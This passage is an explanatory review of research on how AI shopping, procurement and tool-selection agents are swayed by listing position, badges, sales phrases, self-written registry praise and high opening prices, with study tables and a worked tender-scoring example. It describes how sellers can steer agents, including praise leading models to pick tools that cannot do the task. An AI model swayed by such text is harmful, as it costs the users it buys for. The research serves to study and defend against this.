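*Does Rank Still Matter?* (Wadi and Ma, 2026) came closer to real shopping. It compared 7,000 sessions run with five models to data on human shoppers, and looked separately at which listings the agents opened and which product they then chose. The agents searched more extensively than people did. They also opened lower-ranked listings less often, but rank affected them less than it affected people. They were least likely to open listings in the middle, which was not true of people. This resembles language models' known tendency to overlook information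 in the middle of a long text.

At the choice stage, position mattered mainly when the models ran at low reasoning effort, a setting that limits how much they work through a problem before answering. Where models showed a disadvantage for middle listings, greater effort reduced it in every case. Wadi and Ma conclude that displayed attributes may matter more than placement once people delegate their search to agents.

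The fake Christmas deals show that position can still strongly affect what current models buy. The tester varied the order so that each listing came first equally often. The nine models bought the fake in 65% of trials when it was first and in 34% when it was anywhere else, so being first multiplied the odds of purchase by about 3.5. That is close to the effect of the top row on Claude Sonnet 4, although this offer was unusual and many of the models wavered between treating it as a bargain and as a trap. Position may have the most influence in such cases.

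### Why the results differ

Part of the gap between the mock store and the hotels comes from measuring the value of position in money. The ACES agents gave ratings a lot of weight and price comparatively little, so any advantage looks very large in dollars. In ratings, the top row was worth about 0.25 stars to Claude Sonnet 4, 0.13 to GPT-4.1 and 0.06 to Gemini 2.5 Flash. First place among the hotels was worth roughly 0.1 stars on average. The studies are closer on this scale, though the values for most of the hotel models were still well below those for the ACES models.

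The request to the agent probably explains more. In ACES, the customer had no stated preferences, while the hotel prompts gave the model grounds for choosing by describing a business traveller, a family watching its budget or a couple who cared about sustainability. The price-equivalent of first place was $19 for the business traveller, who didn't mention money, and $7 for the family. It also fell sharply in ACES when the researchers said that the user was price sensitive. Both comparisons exaggerate the change in position bias itself, because a buyer who cares more about price will pay less for anything, including a position.

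Other differences are less convincing as explanations. Screenshots can't be the main one, because the ACES agents also favoured certain positions in a text list. The hotels didn't obviously differ more from one another than the products did. Hotel ratings ranged from 3.9 to 4.7, and an ACES product originally rated 4.5 could vary between 4.1 and 4.9. Reasoning effort may matter, as Wadi and Ma found, but the hotel models had to name their choice before giving a reason, and most were still nearly neutral. Asking for the reason first changed the estimated weights by no more than 0.8 points.

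The answer format may explain the position effects. In the ACES text list, agents had to give the product's number, while the hotel models gave the hotel's name. GPT-4.1 chose the first, third and fifth products unusually often, and Gemini chose the third unusually often. Neither pattern looks like the result of attention fading down the list, so the models may have favoured those digits. Baig and colleagues planned to separate a preference for a label from a preference for a position, but the models did not return the probabilities needed to do so.

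The studies also cover different stages of a purchase. The ACES agent sees all eight products at once and doesn't scroll or open reviews, so position can affect only the final choice. Wadi and Ma's agents decide which listings to open, and a product they never open is at a disadvantage however carefully they compare the rest. A longer list should make this worse, but neither ACES nor the hotel audit can show it.

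Finally, none of the three models in the main ACES experiment appears among the 12 in the hotel audit. This alone might account for much of the disagreement, since one Gemini model could be strongly biased while most others were nearly neutral. The direct test would be to run the same models on both menus, with the same request and form of answer. *A behavioral benchmark for LLM booking agents* checks individual models by showing each pair of hotels in both orders, so a model that follows position will switch hotels when the order is reversed.

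The hotel data could also help answer the question that ACES leaves open. Because the hotels' details were random, some menus contained a hotel that was no better than another on any attribute. Baig and colleagues used this only to check their other results, by removing those menus. Comparing how often a hotel is chosen with and without a clearly inferior alternative on the menu, at the same position and with similar competitors, would test for a decoy effect without new model calls.

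## How far badges and sales phrases move an agent

A seller who can't choose where a listing appears can still add a phrase to it, such as "best seller" or "only a few left". Depending on the study, such cues sway AI agents far more than people, mostly have no reliable effect, or are worth anywhere from almost nothing to a fifth of the product's price. These experiments change a listing's wording but not the competing offers, so they measure menu framing, not decoy effects.

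### Two products in two browser tabs

*A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (Cherep, Ma and colleagues, 2025) introduces ABxLab, a program that intercepts web pages and edits them before an agent reads them. The agent had two products from the same category open in separate tabs and had to put the better one in the cart. The products' ratings were within 10 percentage points of each other and their prices within 50%.

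ABxLab presented products in pairs and added a sentence below the title of one product or neither. The ten sentences included a best-seller claim, a recommendation from the review site Wirecutter, a one-hour deadline, "Buy 1 Get 1 Free" and a warning that a newer version existed. With 50 pairs, that made 1,500 trials per model. Including follow-up tests, the researchers ran more than 80,000 trials on 17 models. Thirty people recruited online also made 50 choices each.

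The table shows how many percentage points of advantage each feature gave a product over its rival. An advantage of 40 points means an agent would choose the product about 70% of the time and an otherwise equal rival about 30%. The researchers counted a warning about one product as a cue in favour of the other.

| Chooser | Higher rating | Lower price | Agent viewed it first | Cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
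| Claude Sonnet 4 | 47 | 33 | −9 | 37 |
| GPT-4o | 34 | 32 | −10 | 31 |
| GPT-5 | 62 | 25 | 17 | 13 |
| o3 | 78 | 15 | 13 | 8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 65 | 30 | 5 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 3 | −1 | 89 | 1 |
| People | 5 | 9 | 4 | 10 |

The models differed most clearly from people in how they responded to ratings. A higher rating shifted choices toward a product by 34 to 81 points for 14 of the models, but by only 5 points for human shoppers. Preferring the better-rated product isn't a mistake in itself, but some of these ratings carried little information. One headset's 70% rating, for example, was based on only two reviews.

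The evidence that agents are more sensitive to cues than people are is weaker. Cherep and colleagues write that agents exceeded human susceptibility on every dimension they measured, but the cue affected nine of the 17 models less than it affected people. The average effect across models was larger than the effect on people, at about 15 points, because five models had effects of 30 points or more. The human figures are also imprecise. The 9-point advantage for the cheaper product was not statistically significant, and the true figure could easily be zero or twice as large.

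Cues had much larger effects when the paired products had the same price as well as the same rating. The advantage then reached 62 points for GPT-4o and 56 for Claude Sonnet 4. The human shoppers did not see these pairs, so we don't know whether they would also have relied more on the cue.

The Wirecutter recommendation had the largest average effect on the models, and it also seems to account for most of the effect on people. "Buy 1 Get 1 Free" came second and the best-seller claim third. The free second item is a real benefit to a buyer who wants two, so the average combines the effects of sales language and better offers. But the offer's effect was nearly as large for durables that people need only one of, such as mirrors and projectors (37 points), as for consumables they buy often, such as chocolate and deodorant (42 points).

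The researchers then told six of the models what the user wanted. When the prompt said that the user did not trust expert recommendations, the cues had almost no influence. When it said the user valued them highly, the agents followed the cue almost every time and largely ignored price and rating. Statements about price and ratings had similar effects. An agent this responsive to stated preferences is easy to protect from badges, but it may also give a remark more weight than the user intended. If the workshop owner mentions a tight budget, the agent could choose the cheapest pump even when a much better one costs a few dollars more.

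### A game in which looking costs points

ABxLab's pairs of products have no objectively right answer, so its results can't show whether an agent loses anything by following a cue. Cherep, Maes and Singh (2026), in *AI agents are sensitive to nudges*, used a game in which that loss can be measured. Players see a grid in which each row is a prize worth a certain number of points, each column is a basket, and each cell hides how many of that prize the basket contains. They choose one basket and score its value, usually minus two points for each cell they revealed. Choosing at random earns 150 points on average, and the best strategy earns about 184.

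The researchers compared 14 models with people who had played the same game in an earlier study. In one version, the default was always the basket with the most prizes, regardless of what they were worth. People chose that basket 51% of the time when it was unmarked and 88% when it was the default. Seven models chose the default in 94–100% of trials.

However, following the default raised people's average score from 161 to 175, and nearly all the models scored between 175 and 179 with it. GPT-4o Mini scored only 143 when it had to search for itself, which is worse than choosing at random, so accepting every default is a good policy for a model that searches this badly.

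In another version, the game suggested a basket picked at random. People took the suggestion 35% of the time if it came before their first choice and 25% if it came afterwards. Many models took it more often than people did, although o3 Mini took only 7% of late suggestions. People's scores barely changed, and most models scored well below people.

Even a random suggestion can be informative, because the game reveals the suggested basket's largest cell without deducting points. The team's earlier preprint, *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges* (Cherep, Maes and Singh, 2025), shows a game with prizes worth 19 and 11 points in which the suggested basket holds eight of the 19-point prize. That basket is worth at least 152 points and an unseen basket averages 150, so a player who accepts the suggestion without looking further does at least slightly better than chance.

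In a third version, which made one row cheaper to reveal, the models' responses look more like errors. When that row was not the most valuable one, people started there 57% of the time, while most models did so in 83–100% of trials. A lower price is some reason to look at a row first, but these models seem to have given it far more weight than people did.

The strongest reasoning models in the study, including o3, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, responded to these cues about as much as people did. But more reasoning did not always help. As reasoning effort rose from minimal to medium, GPT-5 became less likely to start with a cheap but less valuable row, while Gemini 2.5 Pro became more likely to do so. At medium effort, the models accepted the default less often than people did, even though accepting it was usually worthwhile. When a default was offered, GPT-5 also cost nearly 30 times as much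 to run at low effort as at minimal effort, and over 100 times as much at medium effort.

*Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, which varied the reason for a purchase and its setting, also found that neither larger models nor more reasoning reliably reduced the effect of context. In some models, step-by-step reasoning increased it.

Developers can't filter out all such cues, because every shop has to put some product first and describe it somehow. Cherep told Dolan (2026), in *AI models are far more susceptible to misleading nudges than humans*, that an attack on an agent can potentially be detected and removed, but that nudges will always exist.

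### Why only star ratings looked reliable

Sabbah and Acar (2026) give marketers almost the opposite advice in *Research*, a Harvard Business Review article that reports tests of eight common promotional devices on four AI models. Only product ratings consistently influenced the models much as they influence human buyers. Scarcity notices and crossed-out prices had inconsistent effects or made the models less likely to choose a product. Sabbah and Acar advise sellers to concentrate on competitive prices and genuine reviews, and warn that more advanced agents may penalise obvious marketing.

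The two sets of findings are compatible, because a cue can have a large effect on one model and the opposite effect on another. In later tests with two otherwise equivalent products, GPT-4o chose the one with the notice "Only a few left in stock" 95% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose it 19% of the time. Anyone looking for a cue that works on every model would reject this one, even though it nearly decides GPT-4o's choice. Besbes and colleagues similarly found that agents in their mock store mostly responded in the same direction as people, but by very different amounts.

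Sabbah and Acar advise sellers to treat each model as a separate market segment and to adapt their promotions to the agent visiting the site. Sellers who do this can use cues that work on only some models, but they need to recognise the agent, know which cues influence it, and test again after each model update.

### The price that cancels a cue

In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) directly measured how much a cue might cost a buyer, which a change in choice share does not show. They wrote pairs of product listings with different names, neutral descriptions of similar length, and the same price, rating, number of ratings and specifications. In one pair, both listings were for wireless headphones priced at $129.99 and rated 4.4 out of 5 by 4,400 customers. The researchers added a cue to one description and asked the model which product it would recommend, allowing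 only "Left" or "Right" as an answer.

The researchers then raised the price of the product with the cue by 0, 2, 4, 6, 8, 12, 18 and 26%, using six pairs of headphones and running 24 trials per pair at each price. The cue appeared equally often on each product and on each side. A model that always picks the left-hand product would therefore choose the product with the cue exactly 50% of the time, which looks like indifference, so the researchers also checked for position effects.

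The price-equivalent is the premium at which the product with the cue wins only half the time. If S(g) is its share of choices when it costs a fraction g more than its rival, then

PE = the smallest g at which S(g) ≤ 1/2.

The researchers estimate this point by drawing a straight line between neighbouring prices. For example, if the share were 58% at a 12% premium and 46% at an 18% premium, the line would cross 50% at a 16% premium.

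The study covered 113,472 trials on seven models, about half of them on GPT-4o. When a product carried the sentence "Our best-selling model, chosen by over 10,000 customers", GPT-4o kept recommending it at least half the time until it cost 12.9% more than its rival. On a $130 pair of headphones, that is about $17.

### Why equal shares can hide different prices

When prices were equal, GPT-4o chose the headphones with the added sentence at least 95% of the time for six of the sentences tested. The first six rows of the table show how differently it valued those sentences.

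| What the listing adds | Share at equal price | Price-equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| "The #1 best-selling model, chosen by over 100,000 customers." | 100% | 21.4% |
| "Recommended by audio experts." | 100% | 19.8% |
| "Our best-selling model, chosen by over 10,000 customers." | 100% | 12.9% |
| The same claim, against a rival with a neutral sentence | at least 95% | 10.6% |
| A statement that each unit has a printed serial number | 99% | 2.0% |
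| "Only a few left in stock." | 95% | 1.6% |
| "9 out of 10 buyers keep it", against "1 out of 10 buyers returns it" | 72% | 22.3% |

One reason is that a share can't rise above 100%. Suppose the cue adds δ to a product's score and each percentage point of extra price takes away λ. In a logit model, the product's share is then

S(g) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(δ − λg))), with g in percentage points.

The share falls to one half when δ = λg, so the price-equivalent is δ/λ. At equal price, a cue with δ = 6 loses about one choice in 400, and a cue with δ = 9 about one in 8,000. The experiment had 144 trials at each price, so both cues would probably show a share of 100%, even though their price-equivalents would be 20% and 30% with λ at 0.3.

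This can't explain the last two rows. The scarcity notice had a higher share at equal price than the sentence about buyers keeping the product, but its price-equivalent was about one fourteenth as large. If λ were the same for every cue, a cue with a higher share at equal price would always have a higher price-equivalent.

The cues also changed how strongly price affected the model's choices. Without a cue, each percentage point of extra price reduced the log-odds of choosing the more expensive product by about 1.1. The reduction was about 0.3 with the claim of 10,000 customers and about 0.1 with the sentence about keeping the product. GPT-4o seems to have used the scarcity notice mainly to break ties and ignored it almost as soon as the prices differed. The sentence about keeping the product swayed the model in fewer ties, but when it did, the model would still choose that product at a much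 higher price.

The serial number is a starker example because it gives no information about the headphones' quality, yet the agent chose the pair with it 99% of the time when prices were equal. In an experiment that recorded only choice shares, the serial number would have seemed as influential as an expert recommendation.

The exact percentages are less reliable than the broad differences. The figure for the claim of 10,000 customers ranged from 10% to more than 26% across the six pairs of headphones, and from 10% to 18% when the question to the model was reworded. The four popularity claims kept the same order of strength under every wording. A second set of tests, with coffee machines, gave similar results for most cues.

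This kind of test is useful to sellers too. In another experiment, Buecheler and colleagues measured nine cues on each of five pairs of headphones, picked the one with the highest price-equivalent, and measured it again with new trials. The chosen cue was worth 13 percentage points more than the average of the nine. Expert recommendations ranked highest on all five pairs. The researchers also combined popularity, expert and scarcity claims and found no sign that the cues strengthened or weakened one another, though with only six pairs they could have missed a moderate effect. A seller could therefore plausibly gain more by using several cues together.

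### Other models, including Jev

GPT-4o's profile does not carry over to other models. The table shows price-equivalents for headphones.

| Cue | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Llama 3.3 70B | Jev |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 1,000 customers | 1.3% | 0.4% | 0% | 0% |
| Best-selling, more than 10,000 customers | 12.9% | 1.8% | 13.4% | 2.0% |
| Number one, more than 100,000 customers | 21.4% | 8.0% | 15.1% | 15.4% |
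| Audio experts | 19.8% | 1.6% | 14.0% | 1.5% |
| Only a few left | 1.6% | 0% or less | 0% | 0.3% |
| Buyers keep it, against buyers return it | 22.3% | 7.6% | 0% | 0% |

A low price-equivalent can mean that the cue is weak or that the model is very sensitive to price. At equal prices, Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the product with the expert recommendation 75% of the time, so the recommendation did influence it, but a small price difference cancelled the effect. Amazon's Nova Micro kept choosing products with stronger popularity claims even when they cost more than twice as much as their rivals. However, it also chose the more expensive of two identical products 44% of the time when the difference was 10%, so its very large price-equivalents reflect its indifference to price more than the strength of the cues.

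Averages across products can mislead as well. Claude's figure for the claim of 10,000 customers is 1.8%, but the median across its six product pairs is 10%. The researchers average the choice curves before finding where the averaged curve falls to one half, so a few pairs on which Claude quickly switches to the cheaper product can lower that point considerably.

Most cues had little effect on Jev, the decision model whose odds between two labels shift when a third is added. The exception was the claim to be the number one model with over 100,000 customers, which was worth a price difference of 15.4%. Jev chose the expert-recommended option in every trial at equal price, but the recommendation was worth a price difference of only 1.5%. When "audio experts" recommended a coffee machine, Jev never chose it in 144 trials at equal price.

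However, Jev's results depended heavily on position. When the two products had the same price and no cue separated them, it always chose the first. This is consistent with the finding that Jev barely favoured the first of two labels. The researchers here counted only which product received the higher probability, so even a very slight preference is enough to decide every tie. When a product carried the strongest popularity claim, Jev still preferred it at a 26% premium if it came first, but switched to the other product at a 4.2% premium if it came second.

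The value of the claim of 10,000 customers also depended on format. It rose from 2.0% to 10.8% when the researchers gave Jev the same product details as structured data instead of plain text. A platform could therefore change a sales phrase's value just by changing the format of the listings it sends to an agent.

### Near-identical products magnify a cue

A model that has to choose between two equivalent products will use whatever difference it can find. Tests with such pairs make small influences easy to detect, but they exaggerate how many purchases those influences would change in an ordinary shop.

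In a logit model, suppose a cue adds 1 to a product's score. If the two products are otherwise equal, the cue raises that product's share of choices from 50% to 73%. If the rival is clearly better, with a score 4 higher, the cue raises the share from 1.8% to only 4.7%. The cue is equally strong in both cases, but it changes 23 choices in 100 in the first and about three in the second.

ABxLab found that the cue had more influence when the products' prices were equal. On pairs with equal ratings but different prices, the cue gave a product an advantage of 22 points with GPT-5 and 19 with o3. With prices set equal on the same pairs, the same cue gave advantages of 53 and 48 points. *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* found the same pattern with its shopping contexts, which had the most influence when the model was close to undecided.

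A smaller ABxLab test with three products supports the same conclusion. The cue's advantage was 25 points with Claude Sonnet 4 and 5 points with o3, compared with 37 and 8 in the main test. The advantage of having the highest rating was 74 points with Claude Sonnet 4 and 98 with o3. The test used only 20 sets of products, so it is uncertain exactly how much the cue's advantage shrank.

Near-ties occur in real shops, where several sellers may offer almost the same product at almost the same price, but a cue that decides between two identical headphones at $130 costs the buyer nothing. The buyer loses when the cue leads the agent to pass over a better offer or lets the seller charge more. The price-equivalent is therefore more informative than the choice share, because it measures how much more the agent would let the buyer pay. It still comes from a choice between two products with no other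 differences, and a model choosing among eight products with different ratings may weigh price and sales phrases differently.

### When a popularity claim deserves belief

Buecheler and colleagues point out that a high price-equivalent does not prove that a model is irrational, because a popularity claim, like a badge, can carry information about quality. Suppose a bad pair of headphones is worthless and a good pair is worth $130. Paying $17 more because of a popularity claim then makes sense only if the claim raises the chance of getting a good pair by at least 13 percentage points. Assuming that large an increase might be reasonable for an unknown product with no reviews, but it's hard to justify when both products have a rating of 4.4 from 4,400 customers.

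The claim of 10,000 customers also adds little to what those listings already show. If fewer than 44% of buyers leave a rating, a product with 4,400 ratings has more than 10,000 buyers, and the same goes for its rival. "Our best-selling model" compares the product only with the same seller's other models. By this reasoning, GPT-4o was right to give almost no weight to a claim of over 1,000 customers, which the number of ratings already implied. A claim of 100,000 customers would add information if the agent had some reason to believe it.

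The source of a claim therefore matters a lot. A platform can count sales across all its sellers, and an agent on the open web can check whether Wirecutter recommends a product. A seller's own "best-selling" claim, like a badge that suppliers award themselves, should count for little unless somebody checks it.

Some of the models' behaviour suggests that they assess whether a claim is relevant to the product. For a coffee machine, GPT-4o treated a recommendation from "coffee experts" as worth 21.6% of the price and one from "audio experts" as worth 1.9%. Neither recommendation names an expert or gives anything the model could check, so GPT-4o appears to respond to a claim's relevance without verifying that it is true.

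GPT-4o made a clearer mistake with the sentences about returns. It would pay 22.3% more for headphones described with "9 out of 10 buyers keep it" than with "1 out of 10 buyers returns it". Both sentences describe the same return rate, so a buyer has almost no reason to pay more for either product. GPT-4o correctly gave no extra value to a rating of 4.8 out of 5 over 9.6 out of 10, or to "25% of shoppers" over "1 in 4", so the word "returns" seems to have caused the error rather than the arithmetic. Llama 3.3 70B and Jev would pay nothing extra for the "keep it" sentence.

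## Supplier selection: tenders, contract menus and software tools

Organisations have to explain their purchases more often than individual shoppers do, so many of them set out how they will judge offers before any arrive. EU rules require public buyers to publish their criteria, the weight of each and the method of calculation. Some buyers also set a quality threshold and reject any bid below it, however cheap. Private firms have more freedom and often negotiate, but consumer law generally does not protect them if a purchase goes badly.

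Fixed criteria should leave less room for a decoy than a shop's web page does. But under one widely used scoring formula, a losing bid can change which of its rivals wins, even when the person or AI applying the formula is unbiased.

### How a losing bid can pick the winner

Suppose a town is buying pumps and weights price and quality equally. A bid's price score is 100 times the lowest price offered divided by the bid's own price. Three new bidders score as follows.

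| Bid | Price | Quality | Total with A and B only | Total after C bids |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | 80 | 90 | 65 |
| B | $125 | 97 | 88.5 | 68.5 |
| C | $50 | 10 | – | 55 |

Supplier A wins if C doesn't bid, but B wins if C does, even though C comes last. Adding a losing bid therefore raises B's chance of winning from zero to one. This violates regularity, the condition that adding an option can't make an existing option more likely to be chosen.

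To see why, call the lowest price m. A's lead over B is

0.5 × 100m × (1/100 − 1/125) + 0.5 × (80 − 97) = 0.1m − 8.5.

A always scores 8.5 points less than B on quality, but its advantage on price shrinks as the lowest price falls. C halves the lowest price and therefore halves that advantage. B overtakes A once anyone bids less than $85, so a reasonable bid from C could also change the result. If C bid $84 with a quality score of 60, it would lose, but B would beat A by 0.1 points.

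C differs from a classic decoy because B doesn't beat it on price. C makes A the middle option on both price and quality, so a person prone to the compromise effect would lean towards A, but under the formula the contract moves to B. A classic decoy, such as a bid of $140 with a quality score of 90, is worse than B on both price and quality. Adding it wouldn't change the scores of A and B, because the lowest price would still be $100.

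The buyer can remove the problem by fixing the price points in advance. If a bid of $100 earns 100 points and every extra dollar deducts 0.8 points, A and B keep their totals of 90 and 88.5 no matter who else bids. *Price-quality ratios in value-for-money awards* (Kiiver and Kodym, 2015) proposes dividing quality by price instead. A then scores 0.80, B 0.776 and C 0.20, so A stays first with or without C. Fixed points require the buyer to know roughly what a reasonable price is before the bids arrive, which may be one reason many buyers prefer to score prices against the lowest bid.

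### How often this matters in real tenders

Buyers who use such formulas often say that the problem is only theoretical. Schotanus, van den Engh and colleagues (2021) checked this in *Supplier selection with rank reversal in public tenders*, using 303 Dutch tenders. They could analyse 211 that scored price relative to the lowest bid, 162 of which used the formula above. For each tender, they calculated whether a made-up bid could change the winner without winning itself.

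An added bid could have made a difference in 14.2% of the tenders that used this formula. Across both types of relative formula in the data, the figure was 19.0% for tenders without a quality threshold and 8.1% for those with one. A threshold of 60 would have excluded C from the town's tender. In 75 of the tenders, no added bid could have made a difference because the winner had both the best price and the best quality.

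These percentages measure how many tenders were vulnerable, not how often a losing bid decided one. The made-up bids were on average 42% cheaper than the lowest real bid, and suppliers might never have submitted them. Removing a real losing bid is a more realistic test, and it changed the winner in only about one tender in 40. Stilger et al. compared 38 scoring formulas and found that, excluding uncommon ones, removing a bid changed the winner about 1% to 6% of the time, depending on the formula.

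Sweden's competition authority, Konkurrensverket (2009), also reported mixed results. Reasonable changes in the lowest price were unlikely to alter most outcomes, but in many tenders a marginal change in an irrelevant bid could have reordered the leading bids. These findings are compatible because a small shift in the scores can change the ranking only when the top bids are close.

In simulations by Schotanus and colleagues, the share of tenders in which removing a bid changed the winner rose from 2.1% with three bids to 4.8% with eight. If AI agents make it cheaper to invite and write bids, tenders may attract more bids, which would make this problem more common under the same formula.

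The lowest-price formula also affects how suppliers bid. *Strategically Analogous Mechanisms* (2026), a theoretical paper on auctions, contrasts it with a linear rule under which a seller's score depends directly on her own price. Under the lowest-price formula, a seller can't tell how many points a discount will earn without guessing the lowest rival bid. Schotanus and colleagues argue that suppliers then base their bids on these guesses instead of making their best offer.

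Countries differ on whether to allow these formulas. Portugal bans them in public procurement, while South Africa requires public buyers to use one to score price when they award contracts on several criteria. The Dutch government buying office that supplied most of the data has largely stopped using them. Where the formulas are legal, a losing supplier can still challenge the result. Monckton Chambers' *Random Effects of Scoring Price in a Tender Evaluation* (2015) works through a case in which adding a cheap fourth bid reverses the ranking of two others, though neither has changed. The loser might argue that the cheap bid should not have counted because it was abnormally low or failed a quality threshold, so the award could depend on a dispute about a bid the buyer never meant to accept.

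### Cover bids

If a losing bid can change the result, suppliers have a reason to arrange one. In cover bidding, a firm that has agreed to lose submits a sham bid to help another bidder. The OECD's *Guidelines for Fighting Bid Rigging in Public Procurement* (2025) list this as a frequent method of collusion. Bid rigging is illegal in every country that has signed up to the OECD's recommendation on the subject, and a crime in many of them.

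A typical cover bid is expensive, to make the planned winner look like good value and convince the buyer that firms are competing. Under the lowest-price formula, an expensive bid doesn't affect the other bids' scores, so an accomplice of B would have to submit a very cheap, very poor bid like C to exploit the formula.

An AI agent that judges bids without a formula might react in the opposite way. In the workshop owner's pump example, supplier C's offer was slightly more expensive and slower than B's. A firm colluding with B might submit such an offer as a cover bid. The bid could then work as a decoy, even if the two firms only meant to fake competition. That depends on whether the agent responds to inferior options as GPT-4 did when it chose between job candidates. The OECD advises buyers not to tell bidders who else is bidding, which makes collusion harder to arrange but would not stop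 one owner from bidding through two companies.

### Praise in directories of software tools

A scoring formula requires a number for quality. If an AI agent produces that number by reading what suppliers write about themselves, their wording can affect the result before the formula is applied.

Wang (2026), in *Advertising to Agents*, tested how agents make a similar choice between software tools, such as services that send email or search the web. Agents often find these tools in registries, which are public directories where each provider writes its own listing. In the main experiments, two small OpenAI models, GPT-5.4-nano and GPT-5.4-mini, each received a request and two listings and had to use one of the tools.

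Adding four kinds of uncheckable praise to a tool's listing, such as calling it "world-class" or popular with developers, raised the tool's share of choices by 44 percentage points with nano and 43 with mini. Adding a checkable fact, such as the resolution of a weather forecast, helped about as much as adding a single superlative.

Praise also led the models to choose tools that could not do the job. This never happened when the praised tool covered the wrong region or language. When its numerical limit was too low for the task, nano chose it in 51% of trials with praise and 16% without, while mini chose it in 21% with praise and 0% without. Nano did worst when comparing the tools required more than reading one number. For a 300 MB file, it chose a tool with a 5 MB limit over one with a 2 GB limit in 80% of trials with praise and 50% without. It chose wrongly less often, in 20% of trials,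 when an email had to reach 120 people and the praised tool allowed three recipients.

Wang split the results by type of limit only after seeing the data, so this finding is less certain than the overall effect of praise. On applications held back for a final check, nano showed the same pattern but mini made no such errors.

The next table shows how often each model chose the capable tool when the weaker tool's numeric limit was too small. It covers four applications for nano and two for mini.

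| How the listings showed the limit | GPT-5.4-nano | GPT-5.4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| In a sentence, no praise | 84% | 100% |
| In a sentence, with praise for the weaker tool | 49% | 79% |
| In a separate field, with praise for the weaker tool | 75% | 75% |
| In a separate field, no praise | 88% | 100% |

Without praise, the format made little difference. Separate fields helped nano mainly by weakening the effect of praise, and they helped mini only when the praise was removed.

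The order of the listings also had a large effect. When the two listings were identical, both models chose the first about 86% of the time. In an exploratory test with neutral listings, Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the first in only 21% of trials.

Providers have a strong incentive to add praise. With nano, praise multiplied a tool's odds of selection by about 23. If two equal tools split the traffic and one adds praise, its share rises from a half to 23/24. If its rival already uses praise, adding some of its own raises its share from 1/24 to a half. In both cases the provider gains 11/24 of the traffic, or about 92% of an equal share. Adding praise is therefore worthwhile unless it costs more than that extra traffic is worth. But if both providers add it, they return to equal shares and neither recovers the cost.

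For this reason, Wang proposes changing the registry instead of relying on each agent to resist sales text. The registry would show capabilities and limits in fields that it controls, withhold sales text until the agent has chosen, and randomise the order of the tools. Warning agents seems less promising, since telling them that some tools were commercial partners affected only one of five models. A "Sponsored" label had more effect, cutting the promoted tool's share by 26 to 34 percentage points in four of the five. Wang did not test the three registry changes together. A registry would also have to check what providers enter, because false information in a field could mislead an agent just as well as praise.

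A tool registry is much like a supplier directory in which every supplier writes its own entry, and the tasks have mandatory requirements, as tenders do. But the listings had no prices, the main tests offered the agent only two, and it could not ask questions. No test compared the same pair with and without an inferior third tool, so the study tests menu framing but does not show whether a decoy would work.

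### Gold, silver and bronze terms

A supplier can also offer a menu of contracts with different terms. *The Negotiation Trap* (Engel, 2024) describes an imaginary firm that makes large custom video screens and has no serious competitor. Its gold contract guarantees delivery on a fixed date, its silver contract lets the firm move the date, and its bronze contract lets the firm cancel the order.

In this experiment, GPT-4o suggested what the firm should charge for each contract and separately estimated how many screens customers would buy on each, 100 times per condition. It did not buy anything itself. Engel combined the answers to calculate profit. The table compares each menu with a single set of terms for everyone. The last two columns use the sales estimates to show what share of customers GPT-4o expected to choose bronze or gold.

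| How the firm offers the three contracts | Profit | Bronze | Gold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sets prices before the customer chooses | +29% | 25% | 31% |
| Sets prices after the customer chooses | +39% | 25% | 33% |
| Same, but bronze is preselected and the others are "upgrades" | +32% | 45% | 21% |
| Same, but gold is preselected and the others are "savings options" | +16% | 16% | 54% |

GPT-4o predicted that customers would tend to choose whichever contract was preselected. But the firm earned less when it preselected gold, its most expensive contract, than when it preselected bronze, because GPT-4o suggested prices about €2,400 to €2,900 lower for all three contracts when gold was preselected. Preselecting either contract did no better than the plain menu with prices set at the same stage, though the gap between 39% and 32% could be due to chance.

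Engel attributes the extra profit to price discrimination, meaning that the firm charges customers different amounts according to what they are willing to pay. When the firm set its prices in advance, GPT-4o predicted that it would sell 117 screens with the menu, at an average price of about €25,700, and 100 under uniform terms, at about €25,300. The extra profit therefore came largely from higher predicted sales. That fits price discrimination, since the cheaper bronze contract could bring in customers who would otherwise not have bought, but nobody has checked the forecast against real customers.

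The experiment differs greatly from a tender, where several suppliers compete and the buyer usually writes the contract terms. It also can't show whether adding bronze makes silver more attractive, because it included no menu with only two contracts. It is better evidence of the advice a language model might give a supplier. If suppliers follow that advice, procurement agents will encounter more menus of this kind.

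### High opening prices

Many business purchases end in a negotiation, where the supplier's first price can act as an anchor, pulling later judgements towards it. In *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?*, Takenami, Huang and colleagues (2025) had pairs of models bargain over 161 items from the classified-ads site Craigslist. Each side had a target price. In one condition, the researchers told the seller to open above its target, and in another, they also told the buyer about this tactic.

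For example, when two copies of GPT-4o negotiated over an apartment, the seller's target was $2,550 and the buyer's was $1,530. They settled on $2,150 when the seller opened at its target, and on $2,450 when it opened at $2,750.

The table shows how much a high opening raised the agreed price on average, as a percentage of the gap between the two targets. The percentages are converted from the study's buyer scores. GPT-4o played the seller against the first two models, and Qwen2.5 played it against the other two. o1 and QwQ are reasoning models.

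| Buyer | Buyer not told of the tactic | Buyer told of the tactic |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 27% | 22% |
| o1 (reasoning) | 28% | 14% |
| Qwen2.5 | 29% | 14% |
| QwQ (reasoning) | 18% | 0% |

Takenami and colleagues conclude that reasoning reduces anchoring. The results for QwQ support this, but anchoring worsened o1's results as much as GPT-4o's unless o1 was told what the seller was doing. Even so, o1 paid less than GPT-4o in every condition because it bargained harder from the start. A buyer choosing a model would care more about the final price than the size of the bias.

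GPT-4o buyers paid more when the seller opened with a high price, but they rated the process slightly higher, perhaps because they had talked the seller down further. Asking the agent how the negotiation went would therefore not have revealed the problem. People's satisfaction with a deal also doesn't always match the money they make on it.

The study may overstate how much of the price rise comes from buyer bias. Prices could also rise without any mistake by the buyer, because a seller told to open high may also hold out longer, and a high first price can be a sign that the seller won't go low. The setting is closer to the smaller contracts that firms negotiate directly than to sealed-bid tenders, in which suppliers submit a price without haggling.

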